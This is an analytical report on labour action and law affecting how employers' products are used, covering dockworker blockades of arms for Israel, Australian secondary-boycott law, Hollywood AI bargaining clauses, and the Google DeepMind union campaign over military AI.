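The first large action in Greece took place on 17 October 2024, when dockworkers and supporters at Piraeus stopped a truck outside the terminal. The truck came from North Macedonia and carried a container of ammunition for Israel. Reuters, in a report carried by gCaptain, put the load at 21 tons. The dockworkers' union said the cargo could make workers and residents "a target for retaliation" by Israel's enemies.

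The Maritime Executive's *Greek Dockers Set Up Blockade to Halt Shipment of Ammunition to Israel* (2024) reported that the port authority held the container and that a union leader faced an arrest warrant. PAME, a union front linked to the Greek Communist Party, announced that the *Marla Bull* had sailed without the weapons, according to WSWS (2024). Other reports named a different ship. The delay is well documented, but it is much less certain that the ammunition never reached Israel.

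Nesvetailova (2024) reported that the terminal operator, a subsidiary of the Chinese shipping group Cosco, said its concession contract obliged it to process the container and that the blockade was on a public street. Such an operator may be unable to agree to a customer clause even if it wants to. Ports often belong to the state, and a company that has promised the state to serve all lawful cargo would have to break that promise to honor the clause.

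Nine months later the dockworkers targeted a shipment of military-grade steel. Israel Hayom's *Anti-Israel protesters block security cargo bound for Israel in Greek port* (2025) describes about 75 packages of it from India aboard the *Ever Golden*. After a protest on 14 July 2025, the shippers moved the steel to another vessel, the *COSCO Shipping Pisces*. Activists told DW (2025) that this was an attempt to hide it. A crowd of dockworkers and others met the second ship on 16 July. The Greek Communist Party's *Dockers and other workers will not stain their hands with blood* (KKE, 2025) says five containers stayed on board.

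Greek law protects strikes that unions call over workers' economic and general labour interests, and it allows solidarity strikes. A strike purely against a foreign war is hard to fit within that wording, and Greek employers often persuade courts to declare strikes illegal. The authorities can also use criminal law against a crowd at a gate, because it is not a strike, as they did with the warrant in 2024.

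### The same ship in Italy

The *Pisces* was due to unload in Italy next. The Unione Sindacale di Base (USB), a radical Italian union, called a 24-hour strike at a Genoa terminal for 5 August. A few days before the strike, the union announced that the shipping operators would not unload three containers of military cargo at Genoa or La Spezia (Vračar 2025, *Dockworkers in Italy win against arms shipment to Israel*). According to Harrison's *European dockworkers block arms shipments to Israel*, the operators agreed to send the containers back to Singapore.

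This is the best evidence that dockworkers turned cargo around rather than just delaying it, because workers in two countries acted against the same ship and the operators changed their plans before the strike began. But both reports rely on the union's announcement. The Greek and Italian accounts also give different numbers of containers, so some of the steel may have taken another route.

The union could threaten a strike over arms because Italian law is the most permissive of the four on political strikes. In 1974 the Constitutional Court struck down most of the criminal ban on them, leaving it in force only for strikes meant to overthrow the constitutional order or obstruct the lawful exercise of public power. The right to strike belongs to individual workers, so a union's no-strike promise does not generally bind them. The main limit is that unions in essential services normally have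 to give notice. In October 2025 the national strike regulator declared a general strike over Gaza illegitimate because the unions had not done so.

After August, Italian dockworkers increasingly acted against whole ships. The *Zim Virginia*, a ship of the Israeli line Zim, waited five days off Livorno in autumn 2025, according to BHRRC's *Italy*. Unions meeting in Genoa set up a system to alert one another about shipments. Progressive International's *Instruments of Death* (2026) reports that campaigners' tips helped dockworkers at Gioia Tauro in Calabria stall 17 containers bound for Israel. According to the same article, the terminal operator fired Domenico Macrì, national secretary of the dockworkers' union ORSA Porti, in February 2023, before the war, and he is still challenging his dismissal in court.

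### The international strikes of 2026

On 6 February 2026 unions in several countries held a joint day of action, and USB struck for 24 hours in Italy. The Maritime Executive's *Dockworkers Disrupt Ports in Italy Protesting Alleged Arms Shipments* (2026) reports that Zim and MSC ships waited offshore or diverted. According to People's World's *Dockworkers halt ports across Europe in strike against war*, USB claimed to have kept four ships bound for Israel from docking. A ship that skips one port for a day still carries its cargo and may deliver it on time. There is little evidence that these ships were carrying weapons.

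A larger action followed on 30 October. The Associated Press reported in Ynet's *‘We won't transport weapons’* (2026) that unions claimed more than 100 ports had taken part. Dockworkers struck for a day at Piraeus and at large French ports including Le Havre and Marseille, but shipping experts expected limited disruption, mainly to perishable and urgent goods.

The unions disagreed with some observers about the strike's purpose. The AP described arms shipments as the main focus, with social demands as a secondary one. The Jerusalem Post's *Hamas praises group pushing Israel boycott at global port strikes* instead described the strike as a protest over seafarers' safety that an anti-Israel group had used for its own campaign. Combining social demands with opposition to arms shipments may have helped the unions legally, since French and Greek law protect strikes over working conditions much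 better than strikes over foreign policy.

### Why no lasting agreement followed

No port or terminal operator in the four countries appears to have signed a collective agreement that bars arms for Israel. The decision about the *Pisces* covered one voyage, and the alert system in Genoa is an arrangement among unions that does not bind employers.

Operators had little reason to sign a permanent ban, because it could drive away a shipping line that also carries ordinary goods, whereas a one-day strike stops work for only a day. The customer can avoid a ban by using another port or sending the cargo by air. In October 2026 workers at a French airport tried to stop a shipment to the Israeli arms company Elbit, so the campaign has already had to extend beyond the docks.

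A customer clause would also be hard to apply. The Swedish union admitted that it could rarely identify the cargo it wanted to block, and the refusals at Fos and Gioia Tauro depended on information from outsiders. A port union would gain more from a consultation clause that required the operator to disclose military cargo in advance, although security laws might forbid this.

### The World Court's opinion on the right to strike

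International law might in principle give political strikes more protection than national law does. On 21 May 2026 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, said in an advisory opinion, by ten votes to four, that Convention 87 of the International Labour Organization protects the right to strike. The convention, a 1948 treaty on freedom of association, does not mention strikes, and employers' representatives had disputed for years whether it covered them.

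The ICJ's *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026) describes a strike as a temporary stoppage or slowdown by workers to enforce or resist demands, or to express or support grievances. This wording does not require the grievance to be against their own employer, so it could cover a blockade of arms.

But the court said it was not deciding the "precise content, scope or conditions" of the right, and its advisory opinion does not bind governments. The convention also requires unions to respect national law. The United States has not joined the convention, so the opinion would not have helped the American dockworkers who boycotted Soviet cargo.

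Bogg (2026), in *The Right to Strike in the International Court of Justice*, argues that the court's opinion puts strikes over working conditions at the core of the right to strike, and also covers some political and secondary action that protects or promotes those conditions. He doubts that it will make the European Court of Human Rights reconsider its acceptance of Britain's ban on secondary action. The ICJ gave great weight to the views of the International Labour Organization's committees, one of which has long held that purely political strikes are not protected.

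Under that approach, a union that objects only to the war in Gaza would have a weak claim. The Piraeus dockworkers' warning that ammunition could make their port a target is a stronger basis for a claim, because it concerns workers' safety.

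## Australia's green bans and its law on agreements to restrict supply

Between 1971 and 1974 the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers Federation (BLF) refused to work on projects in Sydney that it judged harmful to the environment or to local people. Its refusals stopped whole projects, some of them permanently, which European dockworkers have not managed with arms shipments. The branch acted without any clause in a collective agreement. Australia later passed laws that forbid many such clauses more directly than American or British law does.

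### Kelly's Bush

The branch usually acted only when residents asked for help, and it wanted proof that the neighbourhood supported them. It first did so over Kelly's Bush, bushland in the Sydney suburb of Hunters Hill where the developer A.V. Jennings wanted to build. Commons Library's *Green Bans* recounts that the company failed to get the land rezoned in 1968, but that the council changed it from open space to residential a year later. In September 1970 a group of local women formed the Battlers for Kelly's Bush and campaigned for the state government to buy the land.

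By June 1971 the women had tried everything else, so they telephoned several unions. Bob Pringle, the BLF branch president, went to see the women. Union members argued fiercely over whether a left-wing union should support a middle-class group. The women and the union then held a public meeting of more than 600 people, and the union imposed its ban on 17 June, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Battlers for Kelly's Bush*.

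A ban on one site would have been weak if the developer could find other labourers, so union members also refused to work on some other Sydney sites unless work at Kelly's Bush stopped, as the National Museum of Australia's *Jack Mundey, 1976* explains. The museum credits the ban with forcing Jennings to sell. In 1977 the state premier, Neville Wran, said nobody would develop the land, so the union had only needed to hold off the builders until a sympathetic government took office.

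### The scale of the bans and the end of the leadership

Jack Mundey, the branch secretary, preferred the name "green ban" to the older "black ban". Workers' Liberty's *Green Bans in Australia* (2010) counts around 50 of them. Morse (2020), in *The Australian Green Bans*, counts 53 strikes. Hogg, in *Green Bans Forever*, estimates that the movement prevented $3 billion worth of development on more than forty projects (all sums in this section are in Australian dollars). The counts differ partly because they cover bans, strikes and projects respectively. The dollar figure is the estimated value of the development prevented, not the developers' losses.

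One ban blocked a $500 million plan to replace much of the Rocks, Sydney's oldest colonial district, with commercial skyscrapers. Others protected historic buildings and working-class housing. City Hub's *How Green Bans preserved Sydney for the future* reproduces a union statement listing what members would rather build, including hospitals, schools and good-quality flats. In the statement, the union also said, "More and more, we are going to determine which buildings we will build."

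That claim goes further than any of the four sample clauses. Members were able to make it because Sydney was in a building boom, and a labourer who refused to work on one tower could usually find work on another. The Lucas Aerospace stewards, whose members feared redundancy, lacked that security.

The boom was fading by 1974. In June a court cancelled the national union's registration at the employers' request, which removed it from the official system for settling disputes. In October the union's national secretary, Norm Gallagher, set up a rival branch in New South Wales. The main builders' association supported him, and its members would hire only labourers who held a card from the new branch. Mundey's successor as secretary, Joe Owens, and the other leaders held out until March 1975, when they advised members to join Gallagher's branch so that they could work. Gallagher's union then expelled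 Mundey, Owens, Pringle and others.

A written clause would probably not have saved the bans, because the new branch could have agreed with the employers to drop it. Employers could replace the union's leaders by controlling who got hired, without having to win an argument about any particular building.

### Boycotts that harm another firm

In 1977 Parliament banned secondary boycotts through competition law, and in 1980 it added a ban on agreements with unions to carry them out. Both bans are now in the Competition and Consumer Act 2010 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025).

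Section 45D covers two parties, such as two employees or an employee and a union, who act together in a way that hinders or prevents a third party from supplying a fourth or buying from it. Their conduct is unlawful if one of its purposes is to cause substantial loss or damage to the fourth party's business and it is likely to have that effect. The section applies only if the fourth party employs neither of the first two and certain of the businesses are corporations.

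The third party in Australia's section 45D can be the strikers' own employer. If camera workers refuse to make cameras for a drone builder, the section can apply because their refusal hinders their employer from supplying the drone builder. British law treats the same refusal as primary action.

The workers could reply that they wanted to stay out of the drone business, not to damage anyone. American dockworkers made a similar argument about Soviet cargo and lost, because heavy losses to neutral firms were predictable. The Australian wording is slightly more favourable to unions. It treats purpose and likely effect as separate requirements, so a predictable loss should not be enough to prove the purpose. But damage need not be the workers' main purpose, and a leaflet promising to put the drone builder out of business would be strong evidence against them.

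If two or more members of a union act together, the Act presumes that the union acted with them and shared their purposes unless the union proves otherwise. The regulator or the injured firm must still show that the members acted together. McClelland (2016) describes a case in which a judge found no evidence that meat workers at different workplaces had done so, but commented that the union might have lost if its rules had obliged members to obey a strike call.

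Dockworkers face a stricter rule. Section 45DB prohibits people from acting together to prevent or substantially hinder someone else's trade in goods into or out of Australia, even if they do not intend to cause loss. It would cover a blockade of arms exports like the Swedish one, unless the blockade was too small to substantially hinder the trade.

### What an employer may not promise a union

Section 45E applies to the employer, and it comes closer to describing a customer clause than any other provision in this report. For a supplier, it has these elements:

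- The employer is accustomed to supplying the customer, or has an obligation to do so. A regular supplier is covered, as is the customer's latest supplier, or anyone who has supplied it in the past three months.
- The employer or the customer is a corporation.
- The employer makes a contract or arrangement, or arrives at an understanding, with a union, a union officer or someone acting for them.
- The agreement contains a provision that has, as at least one of its purposes, preventing or hindering the employer from supplying that customer. A provision that allows supply only on certain new conditions also counts.

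Parallel rules cover an employer that promises to stop buying from a firm. Section 45EA forbids anyone to carry out a provision that broke section 45E when the parties agreed to it, so signing the clause and carrying it out are separate violations.

If an Australian AI company already sold its models to a named army, the sample customer clause would meet nearly every element of section 45E. The main doubt is whether an army counts as a "person" for this purpose, which would not be an issue if the customer were a private arms company. Section 45E protects existing relationships, so a company that had never supplied the customer could promise not to start. American law is stricter on this point, since the Ninth Circuit read section 8(e) to cover a promise never to start doing business.

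Whether section 45E covers the application clause depends on what the clause restricts. The section covers new conditions about whom the customer may supply, and how or on what terms it may do so. A rule that a drone builder may not put the AI model into the weapons it sells is plainly such a condition. A rule about how an army itself uses the model is not, because the army is not supplying anything to anyone. A court could still find that the rule hinders the company from supplying the army, especially if the army wanted the model only for the prohibited use.

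A condition is not new under the section if an earlier contract between the company and the customer already imposed it. A union could therefore ask the company to promise not to relax restrictions its customers have already accepted. Such a promise could have helped Google's staff in 2025, but only with restrictions Google had written into customers' contracts, not those in its public principles.

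An agreement is also lawful if it is in writing and the customer consents in writing. A customer is unlikely to consent to being cut off, but it might accept a limit on how it uses the product to keep its supplier. The competition regulator can also authorise an agreement in advance.

The refusal clause is much safer because the company can still supply the customer using willing staff. But the Act does not define "hindering", and a clause that everybody was expected to use against one customer might count as hindering.

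### The exceptions for working conditions and the environment

Section 45DD of the *Competition and Consumer Act 2010* (AustLII, 2010) permits some boycotts. One exception covers people whose dominant purpose is substantially related to pay, hours or working conditions, either their own or those of others who work for the same employer. A union may join in, but the exception for joint action by a union and its members covers only employees of a single employer, so it does not protect a campaign that includes workers from other firms.

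The second exception covers conduct whose dominant purpose is substantially related to protecting the environment or consumers, unless it is industrial action. Industrial action includes bans on work in connection with an industrial dispute, and refusing even part of one's duties can count. Residents of Hunters Hill could use this exception today to organise a boycott of a developer, but the labourers who refused to clear the land probably could not rely on it.

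The courts have also read "environmental protection" narrowly. Animal Legal & Historical Center's *Rural Export & Trading (WA) Pty Ltd v Hahnheuser* concerns an activist who put pig meat in the feed of sheep awaiting export to the Middle East, to make them unsaleable there. An appeal court held in 2008 that the exception did not cover him, because he wanted to spare the animals suffering rather than to protect the environment. Opposition to a war would be even harder to fit within the exception, and the Act has no exception for peace or human rights.

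Neither exception applies to section 45E, so an employer may not promise a union that it will stop supplying a polluter, even if the union has good environmental reasons for asking.

Employment law adds another obstacle, because the Fair Work Act 2009 allows a collective agreement to deal only with certain matters, chiefly the relationship between the employer and its employees or their union. Any other term has no effect, and the law does not protect a strike to obtain it. A customer clause would probably fail this test even for a customer the company had never supplied. The two sides could put the promise in a separate contract, but the staff could not lawfully strike for it. A refusal clause is a much more usual subject for an agreement, since it deals with what employees must do.

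### The waterproofing firm in Brisbane

The leading case on section 45E involved the builder J Hutchinson and the Construction, Forestry and Maritime Employees Union (CFMEU), which had absorbed the BLF in the 1990s. In March 2016 Hutchinson hired a small firm, Waterproofing Industries Qld (WPI), for Southpoint A, an apartment tower it was building in Brisbane. WPI had no collective agreement with the union.

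According to the Federal Court's 2022 judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v J Hutchinson Pty Ltd*, Hutchinson's own agreement contained a kind of consultation clause. Hutchinson had to consult employees and the union about subcontractors who might affect job security, and any subcontractor it hired had to receive terms no less favourable than its employees had. It had not consulted the union about WPI. A union organiser accepted at the trial that the union had relied on this clause to push Hutchinson towards firms with union agreements.

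On 11 June a union delegate told Peter Meland, the project manager, that he had instructions to "sit the job down if WPI come on site". WPI did no more work there. Meland tried to help WPI get an agreement with the union. The organiser later suggested that Hutchinson use another waterproofing firm, which started on 13 July. Hutchinson ended WPI's contract in a letter dated 26 July.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the regulator, sued Hutchinson and the union in December 2020. There was no written deal and no witness to a spoken one, so Justice Downes had to decide whether the events implied one. In February 2022 she held that they did, because she saw the threat, the exclusion of WPI and the end of its contract as parts of a common plan. She found that Hutchinson had broken sections 45E and 45EA and that the union had induced it to do so.

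That August she ordered the union to pay $750,000, the maximum penalty, and Hutchinson to pay $600,000. According to the ACCC's *CFMEU and Hutchinson to pay penalties for boycott conduct*, she said the union's conduct was part of a "strategy of deliberate recalcitrance".

Three appeal judges reversed the decision in February 2024. In the Federal Court of Australia's *J Hutchinson Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), Justice Wigney pointed out that Meland had said nothing on 11 June to suggest that Hutchinson agreed. Meland knew of no arrangement, and his attempts to help WPI made little sense if one already existed. It was at least as likely that Hutchinson had decided on its own to avoid a strike. The regulator had failed to show, as it had to, that an agreement was the more probable explanation.

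The regulator then argued more broadly in the High Court, Australia's highest court, that an understanding exists whenever one side makes a demand backed by a threat and the other complies. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v J Hutchinson Pty Ltd* (2025), decided on 2 April, the court rejected this argument by four votes to one, with Justice Steward dissenting. The majority required proof that one party had communicated to the other, expressly or tacitly, a commitment to do what the other demanded. The union and the builder therefore paid no penalty.

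The regulator's argument had practical merit, because the result for WPI was the same whether Hutchinson agreed to the union's demand or only complied with it. A union with a reputation for stopping sites may also get compliance without the employer ever answering. But the section forbids agreements, and the majority's reading keeps it from punishing an employer merely for giving in. The threat itself can still break other rules, including section 45D.

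This gives a union that objects to a customer an awkward choice. An AI company that drops an arms maker after staff threaten to walk out, but promises nothing, has not broken section 45E. The union then has no commitment to rely on if the company takes the customer back a year later. A written promise would give the union something to cite, but it would also give the regulator the proof it lacked in Brisbane.

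The penalties would be small for a large company. The Australian Treasury (2022) proposed raising other competition penalties but leaving the maximum for most secondary boycott provisions unchanged. In 2026 the government raised the main maximum again, to $100 million. Gilbert + Tobin's *New $100 million maximum penalty for competition and consumer law contraventions* lists section 45DA, on boycotts that substantially lessen competition, among the affected sections, but not 45D, 45E or 45EA. However, an excluded customer can also sue for its losses, which on a large military contract could far exceed the $750,000 maximum penalty.

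## AI clauses in film, television and video game agreements

American screenwriters and actors have some of the most detailed AI clauses in any collective agreement. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents the writers, and SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 actors and other performers. In film and television, both unions bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which negotiates for the studios and streaming services. Both struck in 2023, partly over AI, and renewed their agreements in 2026 for four years. SAG-AFTRA also struck against video game companies and reached an agreement with them in 2025.

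Nearly all the AI terms control how employers use members' own work, voices and faces, and what they pay for them. The clause on wholly artificial actors also affects what a studio may put on screen. No published term stops a studio from licensing its material to a particular company, but since 2026 studios have had to tell the writers' union about some licences for AI training.

### Scripts written by AI

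The 2023 writers' agreement lets a studio generate a script with AI but removes much of the financial reason to do so. Under Article 72, AI is not a person and therefore cannot be a "writer", and its output is not "literary material", the contract's term for the writing it covers (WGA, 2023).

Suppose a studio generates a screenplay with AI and hires a writer to rewrite it. A rewrite normally pays less than a new screenplay, but Article 72 requires the studio to pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement for a writer who starts without assigned material. The studio must also disclose that AI produced the draft, and the draft cannot reduce the writer's credit. A second writer hired to revise the first writer's version gets the ordinary rewrite fee.

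These rules concern the writer's pay and credit, so the studio can still put AI material on screen. They apparently also allow a studio to film an AI script without hiring a writer, though it might then have trouble claiming copyright in the script. The studios clearly had copyright in mind in 2023, because writers need a company's consent before using AI, and the company may refuse if the use could weaken its copyright.

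Article 72 also contains something like a refusal clause. A company may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script, though it may require the use of one that checks for plagiarism. The clause covers only how writers work, so a writer could not use it to turn down a project because the studio planned to license the script to an AI company.

### Digital copies of performers

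Actors' main question in 2023 was what a studio could do with scans of their faces or recordings of their voices. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines a digital replica as a copy of a performer's voice or likeness made with digital technology. The film and television agreement distinguishes replicas made as part of a performer's job, for example by scanning the performer on set, from those a producer creates independently. It has a separate category for background actors.

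SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024) explains that the employer owns everything it creates from a performer's work on a film. But it cannot use the performer's digital replica, or let anyone else use it, without the performer's consent and, in most cases, further payment. As with an end-use clause, the employer owns something and has promised to limit what it does with it. The difference is that this limit protects the performer, who can lift it by consenting.

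Under the 2026 renewal, a producer now needs an "articulable business reason" to scan a performer and may not use a replica to replace a performer who is on strike, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* (2026). Children have further protection.

The 2025 video game agreement, which runs until October 2028, has similar terms. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* reports that employers must obtain consent for a replica and disclose how they will use it, and that performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. Without that right, a company with a good replica of a striking actor could keep producing new dialogue.

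The game agreement also sets minimum pay for using replicas made from performances it covers. The International Screenwriters' Association's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Interactive Media Agreement After 320-Day Video Game Strike* notes that the agreement deals separately with "real-time generation", in which a character answers players in an actor's voice with lines nobody recorded. The AI rules don't cover ordinary editing, and Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech Technology* (2025) lists noise reduction and changes to timing or pitch among the exempt practices. A company could therefore alter a recorded line considerably without asking the actor, as long as it doesn't generate new speech.

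### Actors who do not exist

A replica copies a real person, who can refuse consent or ask for money. A "synthetic performer" is an AI-generated character that resembles no real person, so no individual has a right to refuse it. The 2026 actors' agreement deals with synthetic performers by restricting the producer's choice of cast.

According to the union's description, quoted in Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), SAG-AFTRA and the producers agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances". The producers also stated that they "do not intend" to give a synthetic performer a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film.

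The contract does not define that value, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*. It does require the producer to show that the synthetic is significantly better for the film than either a union performer or a digital replica of one. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, argues that this greatly narrows the exception. He told TheWrap in *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* that replicas and synthetics can do almost the same things, but a replica comes with a union member who must consent and be paid.

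His argument is strongest when a producer wants a synthetic performer for a stunt or an impossible shot, because a digital replica could do the same. It is weaker if the producer says the film needs a face no audience has seen before. It is also unclear whether a lower cost counts as value to the film. The union would say the savings benefit only the studio, while a producer could answer that they paid for better effects.

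If the union and the producer cannot agree on the use of a synthetic performer, the union may go to arbitration and seek damages, which need not be limited to what a human would have earned in the role. With such a limit, a studio could break the clause for no more than an actor's wage. But the remedy is still money, and the wording about what producers "intend" may be harder to enforce than a plain promise.

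### Why US law allows these clauses

The replica and script terms easily meet the tests that are difficult for an end-use clause to meet. They cover pay, credit and the tools people must use at work, which are mandatory subjects of bargaining, so the unions could lawfully strike over them.

The synthetic performer clause needs a little more defence because it could cost an outside AI firm a sale. The best comparison is the Philadelphia carpenters, who refused factory-cut doors whoever had made them. The actors' clause likewise applies whether the studio makes the synthetic performer itself or buys it. Its evident purpose is to keep parts for human performers, which is ordinary work preservation. The studio can also grant what the union asks, because it controls its own casting.

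The clause would be much more vulnerable to legal challenge if it allowed synthetics only from AI firms that had signed an agreement with SAG-AFTRA, because it would then resemble the carpenters' unlawful demand for a union label. A ban on synthetics from one named firm because of its military work would also have nothing to do with preserving parts for actors.

### Licensing scripts to train AI models

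Studios own most of the scripts they commission, and an AI developer may want to buy the right to train a model on them. A limit on those sales would be an end-use clause, but none of the unions has won one.

The 2023 writers' agreement left open whether studios could train AI on scripts they owned. Fortune (2023) reported that it did not prohibit the practice, and each side reserved its rights. Some writers keep certain rights in their original material, and Article 72 allows them, or the Guild on their behalf, to claim that using the material for AI training falls within those rights.

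In 2023, SAG-AFTRA explained to its members why it had not won stronger terms. It said that an outright ban was "not something that we could achieve in this round" and that none of the Hollywood guilds had won a right of consent over training. The union added that it too had kept the right to challenge training, although its contract would not mention that right.

Under a new provision in the writers' 2026 agreement, a company must tell the Guild in writing if it licenses scripts to an outside firm for training AI to create new material (WGA, 2026). The Guild can then ask for a meeting about the licence, "including remuneration, if any". Jackson Lewis, an employment law firm, contrasts the writers' emphasis on transparency with the actors' rules on how producers use AI.

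The duty to notify the Guild does not apply when a studio trains its own model or lets an affiliate do so. It covers only licences that bring the studio payment and involve an AI system commercially available to the public, which would exclude a private tool for another producer. The contract also sets no deadline for notice. It requires notice if the company "grants a license", so the Guild may learn of a deal only after the studio has signed it. The sample consultation clause would give the union a hearing before the deal is signed.

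In a summary for members, the WGA (2026) says that the duty to give notice covers licences for scripts or for "the produced projects based on those scripts". The contract mentions only literary material, however, and the WGA warns that the contract's wording prevails. A studio that licensed its finished films without the scripts could therefore argue that it owed the Guild no notice.

Under the 2026 text, the paragraph also does not waive any right a company has under the National Labor Relations Act. The studios probably wanted to avoid conceding that they must bargain over whom they license to, which may well be a permissive subject of bargaining.

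A veto over training licences would be easier to defend than a ban on military sales. A model trained on scripts may do the work of the people who wrote them, so the Guild could describe the veto as work preservation. But the Guild would have to show that it was protecting the writers its agreement covers. If a licence mainly threatened advertising copywriters or novelists, the studio could argue that the veto served people outside the bargaining unit. And if the Guild used the veto only against AI companies it disapproved of, the veto would look like a boycott.

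The Guild has also tried to influence AI companies by other means. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists a December 2024 letter asking the heads of seven entertainment companies to stop AI firms from taking writers' work, and October 2026 court briefs supporting *The New York Times* in its suit against Microsoft and OpenAI. A collective agreement binds the studios, so it gives the Guild no claim against a developer that copied scripts without a licence.

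### The AI Darth Vader in Fortnite

The best-known dispute over an AI performance began in May 2025, when the video game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who could talk with players. An AI model generated the character's speech from the voice of James Earl Jones, who had voiced Vader in the *Star Wars* films and had died the year before. According to Carcasole, in *SAG-AFTRA Files Unfair Labor Practice Charge Over AI Darth Vader In Fortnite*, Jones had agreed to let a voice technology company use his archived recordings.

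In its statement, SAG-AFTRA objected on behalf of the performers who had previously imitated Vader's voice in video games. It did not dispute consent, and it welcomed the right of members and their estates to control replicas. On 19 May it filed a charge with the NLRB against Llama Productions, the subsidiary of *Fortnite* developer Epic Games that had an agreement with the union.

The new game agreement was not yet in force, so the union relied on the general duty to bargain. According to Newsday, the union alleged in its charge that Llama had changed terms of employment without notice or a chance to bargain when it used AI voices to replace union members' work. The law firm Proskauer (2025) concluded that the dispute was about process rather than the technology.

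That strengthened the union's legal case, because an employer that replaces its own performers may have to bargain first, as Fibreboard should have done. It also limited what the union could gain. If the Board had found a violation, it could have ordered Llama to bargain and perhaps to compensate performers for lost work. Llama could then have negotiated in good faith, reached deadlock and kept the AI Vader.

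The Board does not seem to have ruled. Union members approved the game agreement on 9 July, with 95 per cent in favour, according to Frankfurt Kurnit (2025). Comics Beat lists Llama among the companies the agreement covers. Gaming Amigos' *SAG-AFTRA Reportedly Drops Complaint Against Fortnite Over AI Darth Vader Voice* (2025) reported at the end of July that the union had withdrawn the charge. The report relied on social media posts that neither side had confirmed, but a withdrawal would make sense once the parties had agreed on rules for replicas.

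Epic kept using the technology, and Carcasole reports that in April 2026 it introduced a feature that lets people who build their own *Fortnite* games add AI characters that talk with players. Those builders are not Epic's employees, and most have presumably signed nothing with SAG-AFTRA. An agreement about how an employer makes its own characters may do little to control what its customers make with its tools. This is also the main practical problem with an application clause at an AI company.

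Most breaches are likely to be harder to spot than the use of an AI voice for Darth Vader. The writers' agreement provides for arbitration, but the Guild must first learn of a breach. It asks members to report any AI they encounter in their work, and advises them to refuse if a studio wants to transcribe a pitch meeting with AI, because it considers the transcript unpaid writing.

### Complaints from both sides

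SAG-AFTRA acknowledged in 2023 that many of its members had wanted a ban on AI training. RedShark News (2026) objects that the renewed actors' agreement leaves the union with no right to strike over AI until 2030. Only 19.3 per cent of eligible members voted on the agreement, and 91.4 per cent of those approved it.

The agreement's length is a serious weakness because its AI terms describe replicas and synthetics as they were in spring 2026. An undefined standard such as "significant additional value" will probably also become easier for producers to meet as the technology improves. The writers are in a similar position until May 2030. They can ask each company about its AI plans at twice-yearly meetings, but those meetings give them no power to reopen the contract.

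Employers' objections are easier to find in the negotiations than in their public statements afterwards. The Authors Guild recalls that the AMPTP was unwilling to negotiate on AI when the writers' strike began, and Fortune reports that the studios wanted to leave the subject until 2026. The game companies held out through a strike that lasted nearly a year. After they settled, their spokesperson, Audrey Cooling, praised the agreement's "industry-leading" AI protections.

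*AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), by the labour relations consultancy LRI Online, argues that the writers won little and that Article 72 protects the studios as much as the writers. This is partly right, since the studios can generate scripts, set their own AI policies and refuse writers permission to use AI. But the writers had to strike for nearly five months to get the rule on rewrite fees, which took away a saving the studios could otherwise have made at once.

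## Google DeepMind's union campaign in Britain

Google DeepMind's staff in London have no recognised union, whereas the Hollywood unions had bargained with the studios for decades before they asked for AI clauses. Many of the staff who want recognition object mainly to Google's military customers. British law gives them a way to obtain it without Google's consent, but Google would then have to negotiate about very little.

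### From the 2018 pledge to the Pentagon agreement

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders made it promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes or surveillance, according to later press reports.

Four years later Google staff protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone footage programme. Thousands signed a petition and several resigned, according to Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, and Google gave up the contract. Google made its pledge on weapons and surveillance in June 2018, in a list of applications it would not pursue. It said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, so the pledge, like an application clause, ruled out certain uses but no customers.

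Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should cooperate to support national security. The revised principles still mention human rights and international law, but they leave Google to judge which weapons projects are acceptable.

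In late April 2026 Google agreed that the Pentagon could use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". According to Semafor's *UK Google DeepMind staff vote to unionize* (2026), seven AI companies reached agreements with the Pentagon, while Anthropic did not reach one and ended up in a dispute with the Pentagon. More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against their company's deal.

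Google has defended the agreement by stating limits close to those its critics want. Its spokeswoman Jenn Crider said the company was proud to support national security and still believed that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or for "autonomous weaponry without appropriate human oversight" (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot*, 2026, summarising reporting by WIRED). But American law does not generally ban autonomous weapons. Unless the contract has stricter terms elsewhere, "any lawful purpose" would allow much of what Crider said Google opposes.

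### The request and Google's refusal

On 5 May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite wrote to Google to ask for recognition on behalf of DeepMind's UK staff. Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted, so Semafor's headline that the staff had voted to unionise was an overstatement. The CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) puts the vote in favour at 98 per cent but does not give the number of votes. Google replied that the staff as a whole had not voted on a union.

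Besides the demands on the pledge, ethics oversight and refusing projects, the CWU said that the workers wanted "an end to use of Google AI by Israel and the US military", according to Alliance News' *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). One researcher told Nolan that the staff hoped for a role in ethics reviews or deployment decisions, or even a seat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns* mentions two more possible aims, safeguards against layoffs caused by automation and greater openness about how Google deploys its AI. The demand about layoffs could matter in court, because job losses are one of the clearest subjects of a trade dispute.

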